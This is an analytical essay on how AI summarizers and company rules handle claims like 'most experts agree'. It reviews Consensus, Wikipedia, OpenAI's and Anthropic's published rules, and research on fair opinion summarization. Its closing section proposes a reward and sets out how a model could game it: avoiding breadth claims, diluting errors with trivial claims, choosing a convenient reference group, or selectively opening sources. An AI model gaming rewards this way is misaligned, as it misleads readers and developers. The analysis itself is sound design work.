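Consensus, a commercial app that searches academic papers, already displays a count next to its summary. It sorts the papers it finds by their answer to a question ("yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no") and shows the share of each in a bar called the Consensus Meter. SMU Libraries, at Singapore Management University, gives an example that asks whether chess training improves children's academic performance. Of 17 studies, seven said yes, two said possibly, four were mixed and four said no.

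That is more informative than "some studies suggest", because it shows that fewer than half of the studies supported a yes answer. But 17 studies are a small sample. Even if they were a random selection from a much larger literature, the 95% interval for the share supporting a yes answer would run from about 22% to 64%.

The bar and the text can also disagree. A science communicator tested the app in 2025 for *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, published by McGill University's Office for Science and Society. For the question "Can ivermectin treat cancer?", the text explained that there wasn't enough evidence in humans, but the bar made it look as though most of the evidence supported a yes. The bar was similarly misleading about whether fentanyl can be quickly absorbed through the skin, which the text answered well.

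The bar and the text in the ivermectin answer could both be accurate if many of the papers reported effects in mice. The bar would count all the papers, while the text would describe only the evidence in people, which is probably what someone asking whether a drug treats cancer wants to know about. The bar also counts a weak study as much as a strong one. SMU Libraries notes that the app shows signs of quality, such as study type and citation counts, in the details, but a reader who only glances at the bar won't see them.

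The wording also changed when the reviewer repeated a question. Asked three times about taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) during pregnancy, the app twice wrote that "some studies" had found no increased risk of low birth weight, and once attributed the finding to "large studies and systematic reviews". A model could therefore score well or badly on a single answer by luck, so it would be safer to ask each question several times and report how much the signed error varies.

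## Written rules for describing agreement and disagreement

We need a standard for when a writer may say "most experts agree" before we can decide whether the phrase is an error. Wikipedia has one for its editors. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on how their models should present disagreement, but these mainly concern fairness to each side and don't specify what evidence a word like "most" requires.

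### Wikipedia's rule on academic consensus

A Wikipedia editor may write that all or most scholars hold a view only if a reliable source says so directly. Otherwise, the editor must attribute each opinion to a named source. "Most economists support congestion charges" would need a source such as a survey or review article that reports majority support. An editor with only three supportive papers can name the three economists and write that they support the charges.

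The rule is part of Wikipedia's ban on original research, which bars editors from combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. For example, five papers might each find that a charge cuts traffic, but none of them is about what economists in general believe.

The rule also has a statistical reason. Editors usually find papers by searching for the claim they want to support, so their papers aren't a random sample. If 50 of 1,000 papers support a view, a search for that view can easily return five of the 50, and the editor will see complete agreement on a view that 5% of the papers support. Five unanimous papers would be decent evidence of majority support if they were picked at random, because if only half the papers in a field supported the view, all five would support it about 3% of the time (1 in 32).

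Wikipedia's rules work well for copies. A news agency story counts as one source however many newspapers print it, and a lightly edited press release has the same standing as the original, so the trade association's five reprints would count as one source.

The rule prevents unsupported claims of agreement, but its main drawback is that it can allow false balance when nobody has done a survey. Suppose 40 economists have studied whether congestion charges hurt shops and 38 found little effect, but no published source reports that total. Under the rule, an editor can't write "most economists". If the article names two economists from the majority and one from the minority, readers see a 2–1 split instead of 38–2. Wikipedia editors are also supposed to cover majority and significant minority views, but without a count it is hard to know which is which.

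The rule also depends on the source's author having checked how widely a view is held. An author might write in a paper's introduction that "most researchers now accept" something without having counted anyone, and an editor who cited the paper would still technically be complying with the rule. Wikipedia warns that passing remarks may be unreliable, which should exclude many such sentences.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

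The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, has different rules for different kinds of question. On factual questions, models should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should generally give context without taking a side, although they should clearly condemn genocide and slavery. Where there is no valid opposing view, they should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality".

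OpenAI says that when a topic has several perspectives, models should describe the significant ones and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This is the closest that either company's document comes to a rule about prevalence, but OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. New York State voters, for instance, leaned against the Manhattan toll, while panels of economists almost unanimously backed a general proposal for more congestion charging. Giving more attention to either side could be defended as following the rule. OpenAI also doesn't explain what a model should do when the more widely accepted view has less evidence behind it.

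Readers can't tell how many people hold a view from how much space a summary gives it. A summary might spend 40% of its words on opponents of a charge because 40% of people oppose it, or because their argument takes longer to explain.

OpenAI's sample answers don't clear this up. On affirmative action, an approved answer reports what "proponents argue" and "critics believe" without indicating how large either group is. A rejected answer about getting a dog states that adoption "is often considered the better choice", without a source for how common that view is. OpenAI's note criticizes the answer's moralistic tone but doesn't mention this claim.

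These quotations come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither entry mentions a change to the rule on perspectives, though both updates included small edits. The August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could matter when a user asks "Why do most experts oppose the charge?" and no survey shows that they do.

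The rule on perspectives is a default, so users and developers can override it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a set of tests to measure how closely the models follow it.

### Claude's constitution

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to err on the side of balanced information on political questions, and to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Anthropic writes in *Claude's new constitution* that it uses the constitution at several stages of training, and that Claude uses it to generate training data.

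Under this rule, Claude has to judge whether a consensus exists before it decides how many views to present. The rule sets no threshold for consensus and doesn't specify whose agreement counts. If Claude wrongly concludes that economists agree, it may leave out the dissenters, leaving the reader with no sign of the mistake. "Moral consensus" is even harder to apply, because there is no obvious group of experts to survey.

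The constitution's section on honesty is more useful for choosing words. Anthropic wants Claude never to try to create a false impression, including through "technically true statements", "selective emphasis" or "misleading implicature". That seems to rule out writing "critics say" when there is only one critic, or "most" for 51% in the hope that readers will imagine 80%. But the rule is about attempts to mislead, so it doesn't cover a model that counts five reprints of one article as five opponents by mistake.

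Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even when this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. This rule concerns whether a claim is true rather than how many people accept it. Claude could have good reasons to doubt a view that most experts hold and should still report accurately that they hold it, but the constitution doesn't spell out this distinction.

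The same section prohibits "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy. A model would break this rule if, to stay out of an argument, it wrote "economists have different views" about the proposal that the Australian panel almost unanimously supported. So the constitution offers some guidance against both inflated agreement and false balance, but no method for telling which one a sentence contains.

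Businesses that build products on Claude can switch off its default of giving balanced perspectives. Anthropic gives the example of a service that provides one-sided material for debate practice.

### Anthropic's test of even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company checks whether its models treat political views equally. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Both prompts in a pair concern the same issue but come from opposing political perspectives, for instance one asking for an argument for the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for the Republicans'. The prompts include requests for essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

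- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges the other side through counterarguments, caveats or expressions of uncertainty.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines the request.

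| Model (November 2025) | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Anthropic published a score of 28% for Sonnet 4.5 on opposing perspectives and corrected it to 35% eleven days later. The correction moved the model from below Grok 4 and Llama 4 to above them.

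Newer Claude models have scored about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Scores this high leave little room for the test to show improvement.

The comparison between companies is less reliable than it appears in the table. Anthropic ran its own models with their usual system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes being even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. The test also focused mostly on American politics, and each conversation was a single prompt and answer.

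Sonnet 4.5 was grading its own answers as well as its competitors', so Anthropic had other models grade a sample. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time.

Those figures are inflated because most pairs pass. The six even-handedness scores average about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement of 92% is well above that, but it is only about half of the possible improvement over chance. The models' overall scores were also similar under different graders. The even-handedness scores given by Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.86. With so few models, though, one very low score like Llama 4's can account for much of a high correlation.

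### Equal treatment with the wrong numbers

The even-handedness score compares two answers with each other, not with a count of who holds each view. Suppose one user asks for the case for a congestion charge and another asks for the case against it. The model writes three paragraphs for each and includes "most economists agree" in both. The answers match, but at least one is false because a majority can't be on both sides. Writing "economists are divided" in both answers would be equally even-handed, but it would also be wrong about the Australian panel.

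An accurate model might even lose marks, because the grader looks for evidence of similar strength in both essays. On the proposal put to the Australian economists, an honest essay in favour could cite 96% agreement, while an honest essay against it could cite only one dissenter. It is unclear how often this happens, because many political disputes are mainly about values, and a grader could decide that a model had done its best for the weaker side.

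Anthropic suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by public opinion or some other measure of their importance. Weighting would change how much each debate contributes to the score, but a model could still misstate how widely each view is held in every debate.

### The dispute over false balance

Some people worry that caution about the word "consensus" hides real agreement, and climate change is their main example. Americans in the experiment by Myers and colleagues greatly underestimated how much climate scientists agree. Few readers can evaluate a climate model themselves, so the views of those who can are some of the best evidence they have. A summary that quotes one climate scientist and one sceptic may be accurate and still leave out how much experts agree. Such summaries also give a company with a harmful product an easy strategy, because it can make experts look divided instead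 of having to win the scientific argument.

Others worry that declaring a consensus closes questions that are still open. People tend to apply the word to more than the experts agreed on. Experts agree that humans are warming the planet, but "the scientific consensus on climate" can sound as if it also covers how fast the planet will warm and whether a carbon tax is the best response. If researchers hear that a question is settled and stop working on it, later surveys may find more agreement without any new evidence.

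A consensus can be wrong. The standard medical explanation for stomach ulcers was stress and excess acid until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most of them. Early in that decade, a summary of medical opinion could have described the majority view correctly and still omitted the most important new idea in the field. Wikipedia suggests that editors consider waiting for replications before they use a study that claims to overturn a long-standing consensus. That is sensible for an encyclopedia, but it also delays correct new ideas. The stakes may be higher for chatbots. Anthropic notes that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

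Stating the count and the reference group largely answers both worries. "97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change" makes the agreement clear, and Myers and colleagues found that a number conveys agreement better than a vague phrase. The sentence also specifies what the scientists agree on, so it makes no claim about carbon taxes. Readers can see that the other 3% have not reached this conclusion, and nothing in the sentence implies that the question is closed.

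The two sides can still argue about which papers a percentage should be based on. Imagine 1,000 papers about a drug, of which 380 conclude that it works, 20 conclude that it doesn't, and 600 take no position. The papers that conclude it works make up 95% of those that take a position and 38% of the total. I would not call either figure wrong, but the 95% is usually the better guide to how much researchers disagree, since a paper about the drug's dosage has no particular reason to argue that it works. A sceptic can still fairly ask about the other 600, so the summary should give both figures.

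A count also doesn't determine how much space the minority should get. A summary could report 97% agreement and then spend half its length on the 3%, and readers might remember the arguments and forget the number. OpenAI's rule about proportionate attention would prevent this, but a model that allotted space only by acceptance would have given Marshall and Warren almost none. Evidence is a better reason than headcount for discussing an unpopular view at length. A summary can report the two separately, for example by saying that six of 200 surveyed specialists accepted the new explanation but that two recent experiments support it.

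Agreement is harder to describe when nobody has surveyed the experts. A model can attribute opinions to individuals, as Wikipedia requires, but this may make real agreement look weaker than it is. In the example of the 40 economists, a model that had read all their studies could write "38 of the 40 studies we found reported little effect on shops; we found no survey of economists". This shows how lopsided the research is without claiming to know what economists in general think. Wikipedia's ban on original research would probably stop an editor from publishing that count, but an AI system may make it if it has read all 40 studies and they are not copies of one another.

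## Prompts, aggregation steps and training that preserve disagreement

A model needs a count to report accurately that 38 of the 40 studies it has read agree. Developers can ask for the count in the prompt, combine the opinions in a separate program, or train the model with rewards for fair summaries. Researchers have tried all three, but mostly to give each side a fair share of space in the summary. That helps, but a summary can divide its space fairly and still misuse the word "most".

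### Asking the model to count first

The prompt in *REFER* asks the model how many of the reviews are positive and how many are negative, then asks for a summary that reflects those numbers. The idea comes from psychology. People make fewer mistakes with "30 out of 100 cases" than with a probability of 30%, and the researchers guessed that models trained on human text might be similar. They tested five versions:

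- **Plain:** the counting request on its own.
- **Fairness instruction:** the request after the words "be fair with your output".
- **Role:** the request after telling the model that it is an unbiased person.
- **Step by step:** the request after telling the model to think step by step.
- **Team:** one copy of the model writes the summary, a second counts the opinions, a third compares the two, and a fourth revises the summary.

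The test used 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly split, and the rest were 75/25 in one direction or the other. Five models wrote the summaries, and the researchers compared each version against the same prompt without the counting step.

One measure was how far each side's share of the summary fell short of its share of the source texts. The plain request slightly increased this shortfall in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset. The step-by-step version reduced it in nine of the ten, but only by 1% to 6%. The team version had mixed results.

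The benefit was larger for lopsided sets of reviews. When 75% of the reviews were positive, the step-by-step version improved another fairness measure by 6% to 9% in every model except Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama tested, which got 5% worse. On evenly split reviews, it made the same four models slightly less fair.

Llama 3.1 8B often did worse with the counting step, perhaps because it sometimes skipped the count. In one example, given eight reviews of a product, it wrote that the product "has mixed reviews". The 70B version began "Out of 8 reviews, 4 are positive and 4 are negative", which is what a reader needs. The fairness measures don't directly reward that sentence, though, because they compare how much of the summary each side gets. They also wouldn't detect a wrong count.

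The fairest summaries came from a prompt that supplied the true counts of opinions. If a developer already has labels for the opinions, such as star ratings, it makes sense to put the counts in the prompt rather than have the model work them out.

Prompts meant to preserve disagreement can also make summaries less accurate. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, tested a prompt that asks for a summary based on the distribution of opinions. It reduced their main measure of unfairness by 6% to 9% in three small models. But when an LLM judge compared the new summaries with ordinary ones for factual accuracy, the new ones lost more often than they won, by 51 percentage points for Gemma 2, 24 for Llama 3.1 and 6 for Mistral.

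Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, also found only marginal gains from more elaborate prompts when models summarized one political side's arguments. They tried having several copies of a model debate the answer, or one copy criticize and revise its own. It worked better to generate nine summaries and keep the one an LLM judge scored highest. The judge scored summaries on missing and unsupported arguments, so selecting for accurate shares would require a different scoring rule.

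Careful instructions helped more in the research reports that Singha Roy and colleagues tested. When the model also had the full documents, these instructions cut smoothing by more than half.

### Merging opinions before the model writes

Aghaebe and colleagues merge the reviewers' opinions with a program instead of the model that writes the summary. A large model, Qwen2.5 72B, first reads each film review and records whether it is positive or negative about up to seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. The program then considers every possible overall verdict and picks the one with the smallest total distance from the reviews. A language model puts that verdict into sentences.

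When the opinions are simply positive or negative, the distance between a verdict and a review is the number of aspects on which they disagree. Suppose there are three reviews:

| | Plot | Acting | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | Good | Good | Bad |
| Review B | Good | Bad | Good |
| Review C | Bad | Good | Good |

The verdict "good plot, good acting, good pacing" differs from each review on one aspect, for a total distance of 3. The verdicts of reviews A, B and C each differ from the other two on two aspects, for a total of 4. A verdict with only one good aspect has a total of 5, and an entirely bad one has a total of 6. The program therefore picks "good" for all three aspects.

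Choosing a compromise view can hide a split among reviewers. The summary would then read like unanimous praise, although every reviewer disliked something and nobody held the chosen view.

In the film experiment by Aghaebe and colleagues, the method is nearly equivalent to majority voting, although they present it as an alternative. The total distance adds up the distances calculated separately for each aspect, so it is smallest when each aspect takes the majority's opinion. The method can give a different result if the developer rules out some combinations, such as a successful film whose plot and acting are both bad, but the film experiment had no such rules.

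A 51/49 split on the plot produces the same verdict as a 100/0 split. In an exact tie, the program averages the tied verdicts and records 0.5, but the prompt that turns the verdict into words defines only 1 (favorable) and 0 (unfavorable).

The test used 914 films with an average of 94 reviews each. Aghaebe and colleagues compared their method with two others that leave the merging to the model. In Fusion-of-N, the model receives all the reviews and writes one combined summary, while in QA prompting it answers questions about the reviews first. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10 on several qualities. The table shows the scores for how well the summaries reflected how common each opinion was.

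| Model writing the summary | Fusion-of-N | QA prompting | Belief merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.31 | 3.08 | 6.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.52 | 3.05 | 6.96 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.87 | 4.29 | 6.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.67 | 3.99 | 6.93 |
| GPT-5 | 6.83 | not reported | 6.23 |

Belief merging made the scores much more consistent across models. But the stronger models could match it without help, and GPT-5 did better when it merged the reviews itself. GPT-5 scored 6.66 for showing where reviewers disagreed with Fusion-of-N, compared with 5.13 with belief merging.

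The small models' improvement is partly due to an uneven comparison. With belief merging, they received opinions that a 72B model had already extracted, while with the other methods they worked directly from the reviews. For the one film the paper shows in full, both Llama models responded to the Fusion-of-N prompt with programming material instead of a summary, so some of their low scores reflect a failure to do the task at all.

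The judge's scores for prevalence are also hard to trust. A model that receives only ones and zeros has no information about whether critics split 51/49 or 95/5, yet its summaries scored nearly 7 out of 10. The judge may have scored summaries highly for mixing praise with criticism, which they do whenever the majority likes some aspects and dislikes others.

The program could preserve the split by counting each chain of copied reviews once, then passing on "2 of 3 reviews praise the plot" instead of "the plot is good". The model would still only have to write the sentences. Aghaebe and colleagues didn't test this, but it combines their separation of tasks with the true counts that worked best in *REFER*.

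Developers can also choose which opinions the model reads. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) sorts opinions by sentiment, topic and emotion, then takes a small sample that represents each category. The samples covered more topics than random ones and reduced the text to be summarized by a factor of 10 to 100. But a sample that deliberately includes rare views can make them look common. If 10 of 1,000 people oppose a plan and the sample includes five of them among 20 opinions, opposition appears to be 25% instead of 1%. The developer should calculate each view's share of all the opinions before sampling and give the model those shares along with the sample.

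### Training for a range of viewpoints

Training can make a model present several views without a special prompt. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, have a model write several answers to the same question and score each one. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The score has three parts:

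- **Coverage (up to 1.5 points):** the share of the views in a reference list that the answer includes. Points go up in steps, from 0.3 for anything under 20% to the full 1.5 for at least 80%.
- **Uniqueness (up to 0.3):** the share of the answer's views that don't repeat one another.
- **Format (up to 0.2):** whether the answer lists its views in a set layout and then summarizes them.

A small program matches the answer's views to the reference list by similarity of meaning. It pairs each view with at most one entry, so one vague sentence can't count as a match for several entries. Without this one-to-one rule, a trained 3B model's score on questions with five reference views fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

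The reference lists come from ValuePrism, a dataset of everyday moral situations with views that a language model wrote and people checked. Fu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and made sure each situation had at least five views, which left 30,781. They first trained the models to imitate 16,000 sample answers, then used 12,000 situations for the reward stage.

The table shows scores on two test sets. The paper's own test set measures how well an answer covers the reference views, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other is an adjusted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, with a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained models were prompted to give several perspectives.

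| Model | Own test set | Outside benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | 21.2 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 45.6 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The trained 8B model beat GPT-5.4 on the first test, but that test favors the trained models because its questions and reference views come from the same dataset as their training data. On the second test, the 8B model came slightly behind GPT-5.4, which is still impressive for a model that small.

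The uniqueness points kept training from rewarding padded answers. When Fu and colleagues removed them, the model's answers kept getting longer during training and became more repetitive, while coverage barely changed. When they weighted uniqueness and coverage equally, coverage fell from 54.6 to 43.7 on questions with five reference views.

None of the points depend on how many people hold each view. In Wu and Bodhwani's example about car-free streets, the summary that presented the least popular view as the majority's could score as well as an accurate one, so training would not make the accurate one more likely.

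The penalty for leaving out a view that 5% of people hold is also the same as for leaving out one that 70% hold. Since every situation in the data has at least five views, the model could learn to present five even when almost everyone agrees. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a narrow spread of answers can be appropriate when the people it represents strongly agree. A model trained only for coverage might give the lone dissenter on the Australian panel as much space as the other economists.

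Li and colleagues' own training method, FairPO, comes closer to rewarding correct shares. It aims to give every document an equal chance of appearing in the summary, so seven opposing documents should get more room than four supporting ones. For each set of documents, the model writes three summaries: one from the full set, one with 10% of the documents removed from the most overrepresented group, and one with 10% removed from the most underrepresented group. Training teaches the model to prefer the fairest of the three to the least fair. Training also tracks which groups the summaries favor and gives more weight to examples that correct the imbalance.

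In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, FairPO training reduced unfairness within a summary by 12% to 21%, and favoritism towards the same group across many summaries by 62% to 73%. Unlike the prompt, it did not clearly reduce quality. Human readers compared 30 pairs of summaries and judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 and the one from a simpler form of the same training fairer in nine.

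FairPO, like Malon's measure, checks each sentence against one document at a time, so it still doesn't train a model to use "most" correctly. Adding an accurate quantifier could even lower the summary's score.

### Training on survey shares and human ratings

Some researchers train models on the share of people who chose each answer in a survey. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes an earlier method that penalizes a model when the probabilities it assigns to the answers differ from those shares. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) also uses measured human values for each question, and notes that few papers attempt this kind of training.

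*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) applies the idea to free text. The developer chooses a target spread of positions between two opposing poles. An LLM judge places the model's answers on that scale, and training penalizes the difference between their overall spread and the target. In two tests with an 8B model, the spread moved closer to the target. But the method pools answers across questions, so answers that lean too far one way on one question can cancel out answers that lean too far the other way on another.

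These methods match the shares of opinion across many answers, but a reader usually sees only one answer. If 60% of people support a charge, a model could argue for it in 60% of its answers and against it in the other 40%. The answers together would match public opinion, but a reader who saw only one would not learn that opinion was split 60/40.

Work on calibrated wording deals with single sentences, but it concerns how certain a claim is, not how many people accept it. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to give a confidence score after each sentence of a report, using a reward based on a logarithmic scoring rule. In the rule's simplest form, a model that states a probability p receives log(p) if the sentence is right and log(1 − p) if it is wrong. Its average reward is highest when p equals the true chance of being right, so overstating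 its confidence lowers that average.

The same rule would work for shares. A model could estimate the probability that one of the eight independent sources on the congestion charge, picked at random, opposes it. A model that gives 37.5% has an average reward of −0.66, and one that gives 60% has −0.76. Words would have to be converted into numbers before the rule could score them. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does this conversion for phrases such as "without a doubt" by collecting up to 180 ratings of how confident each phrase sounds. A similar list for "widely" and "consensus", preferably with ratings from people, would give those words the numerical ranges they currently lack.

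Human ratings of representation are another possible source of rewards. The judge model in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* learned from 3,600 people's ratings of summaries. On held-out ratings from another 900 people, its scores correlated with the human ones at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next-best model. The judge takes about 0.03 seconds per rating, which is fast enough for training. The researchers suggest using it as a reward, but they didn't train a summarizer with it.

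Rewarding the average score would probably favor majorities. If a change to a summary raised the score by 0.02 for 90 people and lowered it by 0.10 for the other 10, the average would rise by 0.008, and training would encourage the change. The judge also doesn't check whether a summary states the shares correctly.

The Habermas Machine is designed to produce agreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes how one model generates perhaps 32 group statements and a second, trained on rankings by real participants, predicts how each member of the group would rank them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements, and that the system took account of dissent rather than simply favoring the majority. Critics object that deliberation shouldn't be designed to end in consensus.

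A statement that people can accept is different from a report of what they think. Both sides might endorse "the city should cut congestion in a way that is fair to small businesses" while remaining split 60/40 on a congestion charge. A developer who reused the system to summarize opinion would be training it to find wording that hides the split.

### A proposed reward for breadth claims

No published method appears to reward a model for matching its quantifiers to a count. The following is a proposal that nobody has tested. It uses the signed error, which is positive when a claim overstates a view's share and negative when it understates it:

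reward = −(a × average overstatement + b × average understatement)

Both averages are in percentage points and cover all the breadth claims in the summary, with zeros for claims that don't have that kind of error. With a = b = 1 and the ranges that readers give each word, the congestion-charge example would produce these rewards:

| Sentence | Signed error | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Most commentators oppose the charge" | +22.5 | −22.5 |
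| "Some commentators oppose the charge" | 0 | 0 |
| "Few commentators oppose the charge" | −7.5 | −7.5 |

It is safer to start with a and b equal, even though overstatement is the main concern. If a were higher, an uncertain model would learn to use weaker words for everything, and would describe 96% of economists as "some".

Product reviews with star ratings would be a convenient source of training data, because the developer could build sets with any mix of opinions and would know the true share of each. The model would need many different mixes, or it could learn to write "most" every time. It would also need training on written debates, where someone has to label the positions and group the copies first.

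The easiest way to game this reward is to make no claims about how widely a view is held. "The charge will hurt shops, though it may cut traffic" contains none, so it gets a perfect score of 0 even though the reader doesn't learn how many people agree. Rewards for factual accuracy have a similar weakness. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes one that also gives points for detail and relevance, because a model could otherwise score well with very short answers.

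A fixed penalty for each main view without a stated share would help, but it can be too small or too large. If the penalty is 10 points and the model would lose an average of 15 for an inaccurate estimate, it scores better by leaving the share out. If the penalty is very large, the model will guess even when there is nothing to count. A statement such as "we found no survey of economists" should therefore be exempt from the penalty when it is true.

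The model could also add easy claims to dilute a bad one. If a summary has one claim that is off by 22.5 points and nine trivial, correct claims, such as "all of the documents mention the charge", its average error is only 2.25 points. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) applies a small penalty for each claim to address a related problem, in which a model gets more reward by adding many weak claims. Here it would be simpler to choose the main views in advance and score only the claims about them.

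**Choosing a convenient reference group.** A model could also keep the word "most" and pair it with a noun that makes the sentence true. "Most commentators oppose the charge" is false, but "most of the documents oppose the charge" is literally true because of the five reprints. "Most business groups quoted in the coverage oppose the charge" might also be true. Either of the last two sentences could earn full marks under the literal meaning of "most" and still give the reader the wrong idea of the debate.

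The grader should therefore choose the group before it sees the summary, for example the independent sources in the supplied documents, and require the summary to give a share for that group. The model could still mention other groups, but it wouldn't earn points for doing so.

A research agent can also inflate its score by choosing which documents to open. If the reward counts only those documents, the agent could open sources on one side, truthfully write "nearly all the sources we read oppose the charge", and get a perfect score. The developer could prevent this by using the same fixed set of documents for every answer during training, or by calculating the true share from the whole candidate pool.
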